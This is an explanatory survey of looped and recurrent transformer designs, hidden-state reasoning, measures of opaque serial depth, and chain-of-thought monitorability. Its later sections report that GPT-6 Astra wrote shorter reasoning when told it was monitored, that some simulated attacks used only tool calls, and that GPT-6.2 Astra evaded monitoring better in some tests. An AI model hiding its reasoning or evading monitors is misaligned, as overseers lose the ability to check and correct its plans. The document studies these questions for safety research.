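Looping makes the columns of the grid taller but adds no path from the top of one column to the bottom of the next. Mozer and colleagues argue that a looped transformer therefore still can't track a changing state indefinitely. Suppose the state after the first token is ready at layer 5. The update for the second token needs that state, so its result is ready at layer 6 at the earliest, and the result for the third token at layer 7. In a model with Huginn's 132 layers per token, this chain of updates reaches the last layer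 at the 128th token.

Adding more loops only postpones this. A looped transformer can still combine the five-cup shuffles in pairs, but for an arbitrary update rule it would need a number of loops proportional to the length of the text.

Tracking a state indefinitely requires serial training, whereas a looped transformer can process every token of a training text at the same time. Mozer and colleagues describe a compromise in which the model processes the text in chunks and passes a state only from one chunk to the next. With chunks of 100 tokens, a text of 8,000 tokens takes 80 serial steps in training instead of 8,000. The state can't change within a chunk, but each chunk could be a sentence, and the end of a sentence is a natural point to update it.

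### Small puzzle solvers

The argument about state tracking matters less for a puzzle that a model sees all at once. In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence presented the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has only 27 million weights. It fills in a whole grid, then feeds its hidden state back in to improve the grid, up to 16 times. After training on about 1,000 examples of each type of puzzle, it solved 55% of the very hard Sudokus and 74.5% of the large mazes in its test sets. Sapient also reported 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a test that requires working out the rule behind a few coloured grids.

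HRM consists of two small transformers, and the faster one takes several steps for each step of the slower one. Sapient modelled this hierarchy on the brain and credited it with the results. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, examined this claim in August 2025. HRM scored 32% on hidden puzzles. When the foundation replaced the two transformers with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score on public puzzles changed by only about five points.

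Repeatedly improving the answer mattered much more. One round added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. The foundation also trained HRM on only the example grids that came with the 400 test puzzles. It still scored 31%, compared with 41% after full training, so most of its ability came from learning those particular puzzles.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) in October 2025. It replaces HRM's two modules with a single two-layer network of about seven million weights. In each cycle, the network updates a hidden scratchpad six times and then updates its answer once. With three cycles per round and 16 rounds, the computation passes through 2 × 7 × 3 × 16 = 672 layers in sequence. TRM solved 87.4% of the hard Sudokus and 85.3% of the mazes, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1.

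To save memory, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) ran backpropagation through only the last few steps of its loop, assuming that the loop had reached a fixed point, as in a deep equilibrium model. "Less is More: Recursive Reasoning with Tiny Networks" questions whether the loop ran for enough steps to reach one. Running backpropagation through a full cycle instead raised the Sudoku score of the paper's Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) from 56.5% to 87.4%. Giving the network four layers and fewer loops lowered the score to 79.5%.

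So small networks can benefit a lot from serial depth when the answer has a fixed size and they can keep revising it. But they learn one kind of puzzle at a time, and nobody has shown that the same method works for open-ended text.

### Thoughts without words

Coconut, which Shibo Hao and colleagues at Meta introduced in December 2024, feeds the hidden state from one position to the next. After reading a question, the model runs for several steps with its top hidden state as the next input instead of a token. It then goes back to writing tokens and gives its answer. Hao and colleagues trained it on written solutions, replacing the first step of each solution with hidden states, then the first two, and so on.

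The experiments tested the method on GPT-2. The last row of the table is a control, in which the model went through the same training stages but got filler tokens in place of its hidden states.

| Version | School mathematics | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Staged training with filler | 24.1% | 96.6% |

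Hao and colleagues suggested that the model succeeded on logic puzzles because a hidden state can hold several possible next steps at once, whereas a written step commits the model to one. This is doubtful because filler did almost as well in the control. On mathematics, feeding back the hidden state scored ten points higher than filler. Written reasoning scored higher still, but took about three times as many steps as Coconut.

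### Training a nonlinear loop in parallel

Training Coconut is slow because each hidden step depends on the result of the one before. Six hidden steps require seven forward passes in a row for every batch. Passing the hidden state along at every token would bring back the slow training of recurrent networks, because nonlinear updates, unlike linear ones, generally can't be combined in pairs to run in parallel.

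DEER, a method that Yi Heng Lim and colleagues published in 2023, gets around this with Newton's method. It guesses all the states at once, replaces the nonlinear update near each guess with a linear approximation, solves the resulting linear recurrence in about log n rounds, and uses the solution as its next guess.

Suppose each state is hₜ = 1 + hₜ₋₁²/4, starting from h₀ = 0, and the first guess is that every state equals 1. Near 1, the update is approximately 0.75 + 0.5hₜ₋₁. Solving with this approximation gives the second column, and repeating the process around the new guesses gives the third.

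| State | First guess | After one iteration | After two iterations | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| h₃ | 1 | 1.3750 | 1.3906 | 1.3906 |
| h₄ | 1 | 1.4375 | 1.4834 | 1.4835 |
| h₅ | 1 | 1.4688 | 1.5496 | 1.5502 |

Each iteration makes at least one more state exact and usually brings all the later ones much closer to their exact values. But large states require a lot of computation. If the state holds 1,000 numbers, the linear approximation at each position is a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, and combining two of these takes about a billion multiplications.

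ParaRNN, which Federico Danieli and colleagues at Apple released in 2025, reduces this computation by redesigning the recurrent network so that these matrices are almost entirely zeros. The team reported speed-ups of up to 665 times over step-by-step processing. They trained recurrent networks with seven billion weights that predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size.

Xavier Gonzalez and colleagues showed in 2025 that Newton's method converges quickly if small errors in the state die out over time, but can need about as many iterations as there are steps if they grow, as in a chaotic system. This creates a dilemma for anyone who wants recurrence for its serial depth. If three iterations are enough to find all the states for a text, computing them never required a long serial chain. If a recurrence really needs 1,000 steps in a row, as repeated hashing does, Newton's method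 won't speed it up.

### The full-bandwidth transformer

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, use a simpler approximation to train a transformer that passes its top hidden state to the next token. The model still writes ordinary text. At each step, it combines the token it has just written with the hidden state that produced it:

input = (Wᴴhₜ₋₁) ⊙ σ(Wᴳeₜ).

Here hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state, eₜ is the list of numbers that represents the token, and Wᴴ and Wᴳ are learned matrices. σ turns each number into one between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, so the token determines how much of each number in the transformed hidden state is kept. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token.

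In training, the software runs the whole text through the model up to three times. For example, the text might be four tokens, A B C D. A1 is the top hidden state at token A after the first pass, and "B with A1" is an input that combines token B with that state.

| Pass | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C | D |
| 2 | A | B with A1 | C with B1 | D with C1 |
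| 3 | A | B with A2 | C with B2 | D with C2 |

Within a pass, all positions run in parallel, because each needs only hidden states from the previous pass. A2 is the same as A1, since nothing comes before A. B2 is therefore exactly what the model would compute if it processed the tokens one at a time, and so is C3. D3 is only approximate, because it depends on C2, which depends on B1, and the model computed B1 without feedback. It can take n passes to get all n states of a text exactly right.

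The training loss is the prediction error of the first pass plus the average error of the other two passes. Including the first pass in the loss lets the model still read a prompt in the ordinary way.

Three passes take three times as much compute as one, so Wang and colleagues used a single pass for the first 75% of training. When all the remaining batches had two passes, the model worked at that depth but became unstable when the feedback ran longer. They then used two passes for 22% of all batches and three passes for 3%. With this mixture, the prediction error stayed flat through 30 passes, and the loop was similarly stable over 1,000. They don't know why three passes are enough, and training failed with some schedules that used less compute.

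The mixture averages 1.28 passes per batch, so training on 400 billion tokens takes about as much compute as training an ordinary model on 512 billion. The table gives the scores of models with one billion weights after further training to follow instructions. On the two programming tests, a problem counts as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

| Test | Feedback off | Feedback on | Feedback on, prompt read twice | Ordinary model, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary model, one trillion tokens |
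|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 67.9 | 71.0 | 71.8 | 68.4 | 70.1 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | 46.0 | 45.4 | 48.4 | 46.4 | 47.4 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.5 | 47.2 | 47.6 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| Programming (MBPP) | 40.5 | 40.6 | 41.7 | 40.3 | 41.9 |

When the model read the prompt twice, it did better on both mathematics tests, but on neither programming test, than an ordinary model trained on 2.5 times as much text. Feedback during writing made a clear difference only on school mathematics. Some of the other gaps are too small to mean much. HumanEval, for example, has 164 problems, so one percentage point is fewer than two problems. A version that used more compute, with three passes on 25% of batches, scored 73.1 on school mathematics.

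Before instruction training, feedback also often shortened the model's written reasoning. The effect was weaker afterwards, perhaps because the training examples spelled out every step.

Wang and colleagues state that feedback adds no asymptotic depth when the model generates text. Their model has 24 layers, so writing 100 tokens takes 2,400 layers in sequence with or without feedback. But feedback can pass more information from one step to the next. A token from the model's vocabulary carries at most about 17 bits, while the hidden state has 1,536 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the hidden state can hold about 1,500 times as much information as a token, although the model surely uses only part of that capacity.

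Feeding back the hidden state increases the opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can read. Over 100 tokens, this depth rises from 24 layers to 2,400, because the hidden state can carry a computation forward alongside the text. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* calls scaled-up versions of this design especially concerning for that reason. Wang and colleagues themselves list harder monitoring among the design's drawbacks.

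The model may not use much of this depth yet. Wang and colleagues took four answers to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens, and tried to reconstruct the model's stored keys and values from the finished text. Three parallel passes reconstructed them with an error of about 1.2%, close to the 1% that rounding alone produced, and gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions. So hardly anything in these answers depended on a long chain of hidden states. This isn't surprising, because training covered feedback over only two tokens. The result also leaves open whether the model could track state indefinitely, which is Mozer and colleagues' standard and which they think requires sequential training.

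*State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026) adds feedback at every layer instead of only from the top layer to the bottom. Each of the 62 layers in a 27-billion-weight model mixes about 3% of its output at one token into its computation at the next. Because this share is small, two training passes come close to the exact result, with an error proportional to 0.03², or about 0.001.

The model can also run up to four times before writing each token. On a set of difficult science questions, it scored 61%, 15 points more than the same model with equivalent training but no feedback. But Aviss used an oracle to choose the best number of runs for each question, which a real user couldn't do. Four independent guesses at a question with four options include the right one 68% of the time, so the score is weak evidence of how well the model would do in practice.

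### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI began releasing its current flagship, GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth. The outlet's episode description, *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* (2026), refers to a "looping reasoning architecture". According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, an analysis written the day after the report, the report compared the design to Geiping and colleagues' model. If that comparison is right, Astra would run extra loops within each token but, unlike the full-bandwidth transformer, would not pass its hidden state on to the next token.

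Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the computational depth of the company's current models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. If so, they effectively confirmed that Astra loops some of its layers. But Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) says OpenAI disputes the report that a new technique may have made the model's thoughts less transparent. On 5 September, TNW (2026) wrote that the company hadn't confirmed reports that it deliberately gave up visibility for capability. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture, but his statement didn't say how many layers Astra has or how many times it repeats them.

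OpenAI never published GPT-4's depth either. A widely repeated leak from 2023 put it at 120 layers, which would allow up to about 240 for Astra. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses that Astra runs three or four loops. Doubling the depth of each pass adds as much serial depth to a 1,000-token answer as writing another 1,000 tokens would, so a change of this size is far from making Astra a new kind of computer.

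The benefit of looping is also uncertain. Kahn says studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computation. Z.ai found the opposite when it trained looped models from scratch, and Nanbeige's looping saved memory but not computation. The results probably depend on whether the comparison fixes the number of weights, the amount of computation or the quality.

Raschka considers the looping in Astra a minor adjustment. He notes that a looped model can still write out its reasoning, and that if it needs to write less because each pass does more computation, the same would be true of a larger model without looping. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that OpenAI has confirmed Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but also says some people read too much into the news about recurrent depth. Pachocki said he expected monitoring to become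 harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, worried that OpenAI might be using few loops for now and could easily increase the number, whereas an ordinary transformer can't gain layers after training. Published models give mixed evidence on whether adding loops helps. Huginn was trained with an average of 32 loops and could use 64, but Nanbeige's developers saw little benefit beyond two, and the finished models that Digisensus tested gained nothing from looping. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, warned that other companies might go further even if OpenAI doesn't, and urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

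## How much serial reasoning models do without writing it down

The worry about looping starts from the depth limit of an ordinary transformer. A chain of steps longer than one forward pass has to go through text, because only a token returns to the first layer. People can read that text, as can a second model acting as a monitor. Liu and colleagues see the depth limit as an obstacle to capability, but it also gives developers a way to check what a model is planning.

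Korbak, Balesni, Mikulik and dozens of co-authors made this case in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). They recommended that developers monitor chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, though they expected monitors to miss some cases. They also warned that readable reasoning may be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their design decisions affect it. During the dispute over Astra, Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's Pachocki was one of the co-authors.

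The argument only covers tasks that need a long chain of reasoning. Redwood Research argues that the most worrying plans need one, because a model would have to develop a strategy and revise it several times. A single dishonest answer may need very little serial reasoning. Models also write out a lot of reasoning that they could do silently, and nothing in the architecture requires them to keep writing it out.

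### Opaque serial depth

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (March 2026), Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind define a model's opaque serial depth as the longest chain of computation it can perform without passing through something people can read. To measure it, they treat the network as a circuit in which each gate does one simple operation, such as adding two numbers, then mark the points where readable text appears and find the longest path between them. Counting layers would be too crude, since some layers involve more consecutive steps than others and people disagree about what a layer is.

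The example network has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, and the hidden units then set negative sums to zero.

| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding | Setting negatives to zero | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

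Adding four numbers in pairs takes two rounds, so the total depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of both hidden layers would raise the depth only to 11, because each of the two sums would need one more round. Adding a third hidden layer of four units instead would raise it to 13.

Strictly, the depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function and isn't enormously larger than the network. Finding that circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated such bounds by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models. In these bounds, T is the number of tokens in the text.

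| Model | Upper bound | At the maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 steps to the largest model's 11,662.

They also released a program that takes a few seconds to run and gives bounds about 28% higher than the hand calculations. It gave 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model with 11 billion active weights and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, so they suggested that mixtures of experts are probably shallower. But Engels and colleagues later used the same program and got 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture of experts, and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B, which isn't one. These are all upper bounds, so part of the difference may come from the program's bounds being looser for one design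 than the other.

Designs differ much more once a model can carry hidden numbers from token to token. The example column below assumes 50 layers (L), 4,096 numbers per position (D) and a text of 131,072 tokens (T). It leaves out constant factors, so its values are useful only for comparing rows.

| Design | Depth grows in proportion to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that reasons in text | L × (log T + log D) | 1,450 |
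| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D | 1.6 million |
| Transformer that reasons in hidden states for 10,000 steps | 10,000 × L × (log T + log D) | 14.5 million |

A model with a lasting memory of hidden numbers has no fixed limit, because each session could continue the previous one's computation. A recurrent network with linear updates, such as Mamba, is much shallower than the table suggests, because its updates can be combined in about log T rounds. The definition counts the shallowest circuit, even if the software runs a slower one.

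All of these figures depend on what counts as readable, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede requires judgment. They suggest checking whether someone who sees only the text can answer questions about what the model did. They cite Scott Emmons and colleagues, who found that when models needed a chain of thought to do a task, they struggled to do it well while hiding what they were doing from a monitor. The other approach is to look at training, since a model that learned to write by imitating people probably uses words in roughly their usual sense. A lot of training for other goals could weaken this.

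### Redwood Research's version

In September 2026 Redwood Research proposed a more specific version that a company could calculate before it trains a model. A model's output counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people can understand, including code and images. Every token must get its meaning from that stage, and the developers must not have changed the model to use its tokens for a different kind of data. Hidden states, newly invented tokens and blends of several tokens don't qualify.

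Redwood Research also lets each gate perform any operation on two 32-bit numbers, which merges some of the steps that Brown-Cohen and colleagues count separately. In Gemma 3 1B, 22 layers attend only to the nearest 512 tokens and have at most 73 steps each. Another four attend to the whole text and have 79 steps each. Choosing the token adds 32 steps, so the total is 22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954. The earlier method gave 4,490 for the same model, so figures from the two methods can't be compared.

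By Redwood's count, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, and Redwood would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Depth has grown slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token. If companies increase training computation fivefold each year and the number of weights grows with the square root of that computation, depth grows by about 22% a year and doubles every three to four years. Running a model's layers twice would double its depth immediately. A model that took 1,000 hidden reasoning steps would have 1,000 times the depth of a single pass.

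The measure has flaws, several of which Redwood points out. It counts some steps that can't be doing any hidden planning because they use no learned weights. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, repeatedly rescales small sets of 16 numbers, which adds 100 such steps twice in each of its 61 layers, or 12,200 in total. The measure can also miss real problems. If training turns a model's chain of thought into gibberish, the text still counts as readable. And if a group of deeply recurrent agents switched from exchanging text to exchanging hidden states, their depth might hardly change, even though they could together do far more computation without a readable record.

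### Two figures for DiffusionGemma

The opaque serial depth of Google's DiffusionGemma depends heavily on what counts as readable. Engels and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 608,016, 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the model it came from. If the states between DiffusionGemma's passes count as readable, the bound drops to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The higher figure also assumes the maximum of 48 passes. The model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would cut the figure to about a third, or roughly ten times Gemma 4's.

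Each pass gives the next one 256 tokens and, for each position, a blend of the model's candidate tokens. People can read the tokens but not the blends, which are lists of numbers. Engels and colleagues therefore limited each blend to its eight most likely tokens, or to tokens with a probability of at least 3%, and the model's scores in programming, mathematics and science didn't fall.

They then examined the remaining tokens in answers to 800 prompts from real users. Most of those above the probability cutoff were guesses at the final text. These tokens matched the final token at that position or one nearby, or had a similar meaning. Many of the eight most likely tokens were hard to interpret, because the model was often almost certain of its top choice and the other seven were fairly arbitrary. Monitors also extracted about as much information from DiffusionGemma's reasoning as from Gemma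 4's.

Redwood Research still classes DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because it didn't learn from human text how to use the blends, and expects hidden states to become harder to interpret as models grow. For the current model, the lower figure seems more informative, since the model works just as well when the blends contain only a few tokens. But that evidence comes from tests on a finished model, and Engels and colleagues warn that heavy reinforcement learning or a different design could make the same kind of state unreadable.

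### What models can do in a single pass

These bounds describe the longest path in a model's design, but a trained model may use only a small part of that path. Researchers can test how much it uses by requiring it to answer immediately, with no written reasoning.

One test of unwritten serial reasoning is recalling several facts in a row. To name the spouse of the singer of "Imagine", a model has to identify John Lennon and then recall whom he married. In 2024 Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Owain Evans taught models invented facts and asked questions that required combining two of them. If the two facts came from separate training documents, the models did no better than chance unless they could write out the intermediate answer. If the facts appeared together in training or in the prompt, the models could combine them without writing out that step.

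Depth may explain some of these failures. A model might identify Lennon only in later layers, after the layers that could have recalled his marriage. Eden Biran and colleagues tested this in 2024 by copying hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one such copy produced the right answer. They tried many copies per question, so this figure overstates how often a simple loop would help, but it shows that the model often had the knowledge and reached it too late.

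Recent models are considerably better at this. In early 2026 Ryan Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the questions that combined two facts and 34% of those that combined three. GPT-4 had answered about 10% and 4% correctly. No model did much better than chance on questions that combined four facts.

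Another test is whether a model can follow two chains at once. In *Testing for parallel reasoning in LLMs*, meemi and Järviniemi (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to answer three kinds of problem with a single token. In one, the prompt defined a function f on the numbers 1 to 30 by listing its values, and the model had to apply it repeatedly. GPT-3.5 learned to do this up to six times, though it made more mistakes as the chain got longer. It also learned to add f(x) and g(y) for two different functions, at least on the numbers 1 to 6. But it never learned to apply each function twice and add the results, which takes only four applications in total.

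Sums and products gave a similar result. The model handled five alternating additions and multiplications in one chain, but with two chains it managed only about three steps in the first and one step in the second. Plain addition was much easier, and the model learned to add about 50 numbers without reaching an obvious limit. This makes sense because adding 50 numbers in pairs takes only six rounds. The failures with two chains are harder to explain, because a transformer should have ample capacity for parallel computation.

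These experiments are weak evidence about current models. GPT-3.5 is old, and a commenter on the post suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusted only a small part of the model. meemi and Järviniemi call their results preliminary and doubt that they carry over to more important tasks.

Researchers also estimate time horizons without chain of thought. A model's horizon is the time a person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time when it has to answer at once. In December 2025 Greenblatt estimated a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems, with a doubling time of about nine months. The minutes are approximate because a model estimated how long people would take. Think Fast, a June 2026 paper by Gould and colleagues, estimated such horizons for frontier models. Redwood Research points out that it is unclear how much of their ability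 the models in that study used when they couldn't write anything down. Fine-tuning them for the test might solve this problem, but it could also teach them new abilities.

Three and a half minutes of human thought would be 42,000 neuron steps at the 5 milliseconds per step used for the hundred-step argument. The model need not perform a chain that long in one pass, because it may recognise a type of problem that a person has to work through, or do many short calculations in parallel. A time horizon measures what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, by any method, while opaque serial depth limits only how long a chain of steps it can use to do it.

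### What makes silent reasoning better

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026), published by OpenAI on 10 November 2026, examines how training and design affect the readability of models' written reasoning. It measures this indirectly, through how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and through controllability, meaning how well a model can change its written reasoning when instructed to.

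Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training (those with lower perplexity) also reasoned better without a chain of thought. Some changes in architecture also improved this kind of reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. The team concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable.

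The perplexity result matters because it doesn't require extra depth. A model can do more with the same number of layers, for example by learning shortcuts or recalling a fact in an earlier layer. Keeping the architecture shallow would therefore limit hidden reasoning, but the amount could still increase from today's level.

The team acknowledges that both measures are only proxies for monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that the study covered models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, and that in some tests the more controllable models were no better at avoiding detection.

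OpenAI's earlier *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reported more encouraging results. It found that models were easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time didn't seem to reduce monitorability much. It also found that a small model with a long chain of thought could match a larger model with a short one and be easier to monitor. Developers could therefore make reasoning somewhat more readable by running smaller models for longer, but this takes more computation per answer. The two studies don't directly contradict each other on reinforcement learning, because a model can become more controllable before monitoring gets noticeably worse.

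### The readability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on monitorability, including tests in which the model has a reason to avoid the monitor. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to measure controllability, or how often a model changes its reasoning as instructed. When the reasoning chains were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, the rate was 60.9% for Astra, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

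When OpenAI told Astra that it was monitoring the model's chain of thought, Astra sometimes wrote a much shorter one. Some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no written reasoning. OpenAI describes the overall change as a decline in monitorability.

None of these results measures how much serial reasoning Astra does without writing it down. Controllability is a model's ability to control what it puts into its text, and a model could gain that ability without any extra depth. An attack made up only of tool calls doesn't have to fit into one forward pass either. Each call is text, and its result comes back as new input, so a series of calls can form a long chain. Monitors can still see what the model did at each step, but not its explanation for doing it.

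Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on some other safety tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it produced about half as many serious warnings of misaligned behaviour. But *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that important parts of OpenAI's safety evidence for Astra rely on monitoring. If the reasoning has become less informative, a low number of warnings is less reassuring.

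Nobody has established why Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor. Redwood Research says the cause is unclear, but that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Pachocki's statement that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's doesn't rule this out, because OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. *Astra is hard to monitor* attributes part of the decline in monitorability to greater capability. The November study adds reinforcement learning and model-generated training data as possible causes, at least of the rise in controllability.

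The GPT-6.2 Astra system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose most of its value soon, though he notes that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.
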